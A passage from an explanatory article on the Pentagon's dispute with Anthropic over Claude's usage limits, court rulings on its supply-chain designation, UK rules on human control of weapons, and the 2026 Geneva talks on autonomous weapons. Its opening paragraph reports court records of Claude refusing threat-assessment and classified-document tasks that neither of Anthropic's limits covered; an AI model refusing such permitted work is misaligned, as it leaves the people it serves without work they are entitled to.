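The Pentagon has some evidence for that fear. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a conservative site's account of the case, mentions court records of Claude refusing requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted descriptions of violence. Neither of Anthropic's two limits clearly covers those tasks. But the company then developed a version for government work, so the refusals may not be good evidence of what officers would have encountered later.

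Much of the disagreement is about whether the government or its supplier should decide. American policy allows autonomous weapons after review, so "all lawful uses" would include them. Anthropic was asking for a stricter rule than the government's. A supplier often knows its software's weaknesses better than the buyer does, but voters can remove a government whose weapons policy they dislike and have no such power over a company.

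The courts have ruled on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, not on whether Claude could safely choose targets. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the designation in March, writing that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" (The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*). On 27 August she ruled against the Pentagon again, calling its decision "illegal and baseless". The law in her case mainly concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system.

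On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a broader law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the company's actions mattered, not its motives, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the majority had read the word "manipulate" too broadly. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in their defence work, but other agencies may still use it. Anthropic said it was considering all options, including further review.

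The White House had meanwhile tried to prevent a similar dispute with other suppliers. Trump's June memorandum requires that no company be able to disable a military AI system or materially change it without the government's approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company couldn't withdraw a deployed model on its own, even if it had safety concerns. The rule helps testers because a supplier can't quietly replace the software they have just tested. But if the supplier's engineers discover a dangerous fault during a war, they will have to persuade an official to switch the system off.

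The dispute matters for staff work but has little to do with the recognition software in a small drone, which is a different kind of program from Claude. Anthropic's two limits didn't rule out Claude's role in Maven, so the military could have used Claude to plan the first day of the Iran war without breaking either limit.

### Must a British officer choose each target?

Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Forces News reported that a minister later repeated in Parliament the ministry's 2017 assurance about fully autonomous weapons. In *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, the campaign group Article 36 welcomed the government's recognition that some weapons would be unacceptable but complained that the policy lacked detail.

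The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that by June 2026 defence ministers were re-examining whether people should always choose the targets. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop but also "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) quotes a defence official who argued that "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop".

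MiGFlug's *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026), an aviation blog post, describes a government investment plan of 30 June that includes more than £5 billion for drones. According to the post, the government expects at least some future weapons to attack without a person authorising each strike.

This may be a smaller change than it sounds, because the 2022 wording never clearly required a person to choose each target. An officer who draws a search box, sets a time limit and picks a type of target is involved in the attack, and a government lawyer could argue that her involvement fits the context.

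The argument that Britain must keep up with its adversaries is sound on speed and jamming. If Russia can attack without a radio link and Britain can't, British troops will be at a disadvantage. But Britain must still take precautions to protect civilians, even if its enemy is indifferent to them, and unlike the United States, it is a party to Additional Protocol I.

### What did countries agree in Geneva?

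In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide what to do after more than a decade of talks. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty to prohibit or restrict lethal autonomous weapons, according to Khaama Press. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

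The talks ended with a weaker result, which gives experts until 2028 to work out an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Stop Killer Robots campaign called it a "watered-down mandate".

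Supporters of a treaty argue that these weapons raise problems that existing law does not clearly resolve, and that the technology is advancing faster than diplomacy. For example, two careful lawyers could disagree about whether it was lawful to launch the drone that searches for rocket launchers. A treaty could settle the question by limiting where and for how long such a drone may search.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest, Anews reports. This would still allow missile interceptors and, within limits, drones that attack landing ships. The ban on targeting people might be easier to check than a general limit on autonomy, because an unencrypted target list like the one from the Zaporizhzhia drone would show whether people were among the targets. "Unpredictable"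 is a much vaguer standard, since every learned recognition program makes some mistakes that its engineers didn't foresee.

The United States has long maintained that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that non-binding commitments are the better way to add to it. Its delegates in Geneva hesitated to accept a binding treaty, though they pointed out that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control of these weapons that same week (Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report). Existing law does prohibit sending a drone at a crowd of civilians. The weakness of the American position is that the law relies heavily on words such as "feasible" and "excessive", which each government mostly interprets for itself.

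Russia wanted each state to decide for itself on human control. Diplomats quoted by Antena 3 accused Russia of deliberate obstruction and said the Americans had looked for a compromise. Those diplomats opposed Russia's position, but Russia also has an interest in the result because it is probably already using autonomous drones in Ukraine.

The other military powers are hard to sort into supporters and opponents of a binding agreement. Antena 3 lists European and NATO states, China and Iran among those open to a new protocol, which would normally be binding. But it also says that Britain, France, Germany and Turkey, all NATO members, prefer a non-binding agreement, as do Japan and South Korea. Some of these governments may be willing to join a protocol if everyone else does, while hoping for something weaker.

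If the experts fail to agree by 2028, supporters of a treaty could write one elsewhere, without Russia's consent. Countries did this with cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and neither did Ukraine, where both sides have used the weapons since 2022. A new treaty made the same way would probably start without the countries that have the most autonomous weapons. Taiwan, which isn't a member of the UN, might not be able to join even if it wanted to.
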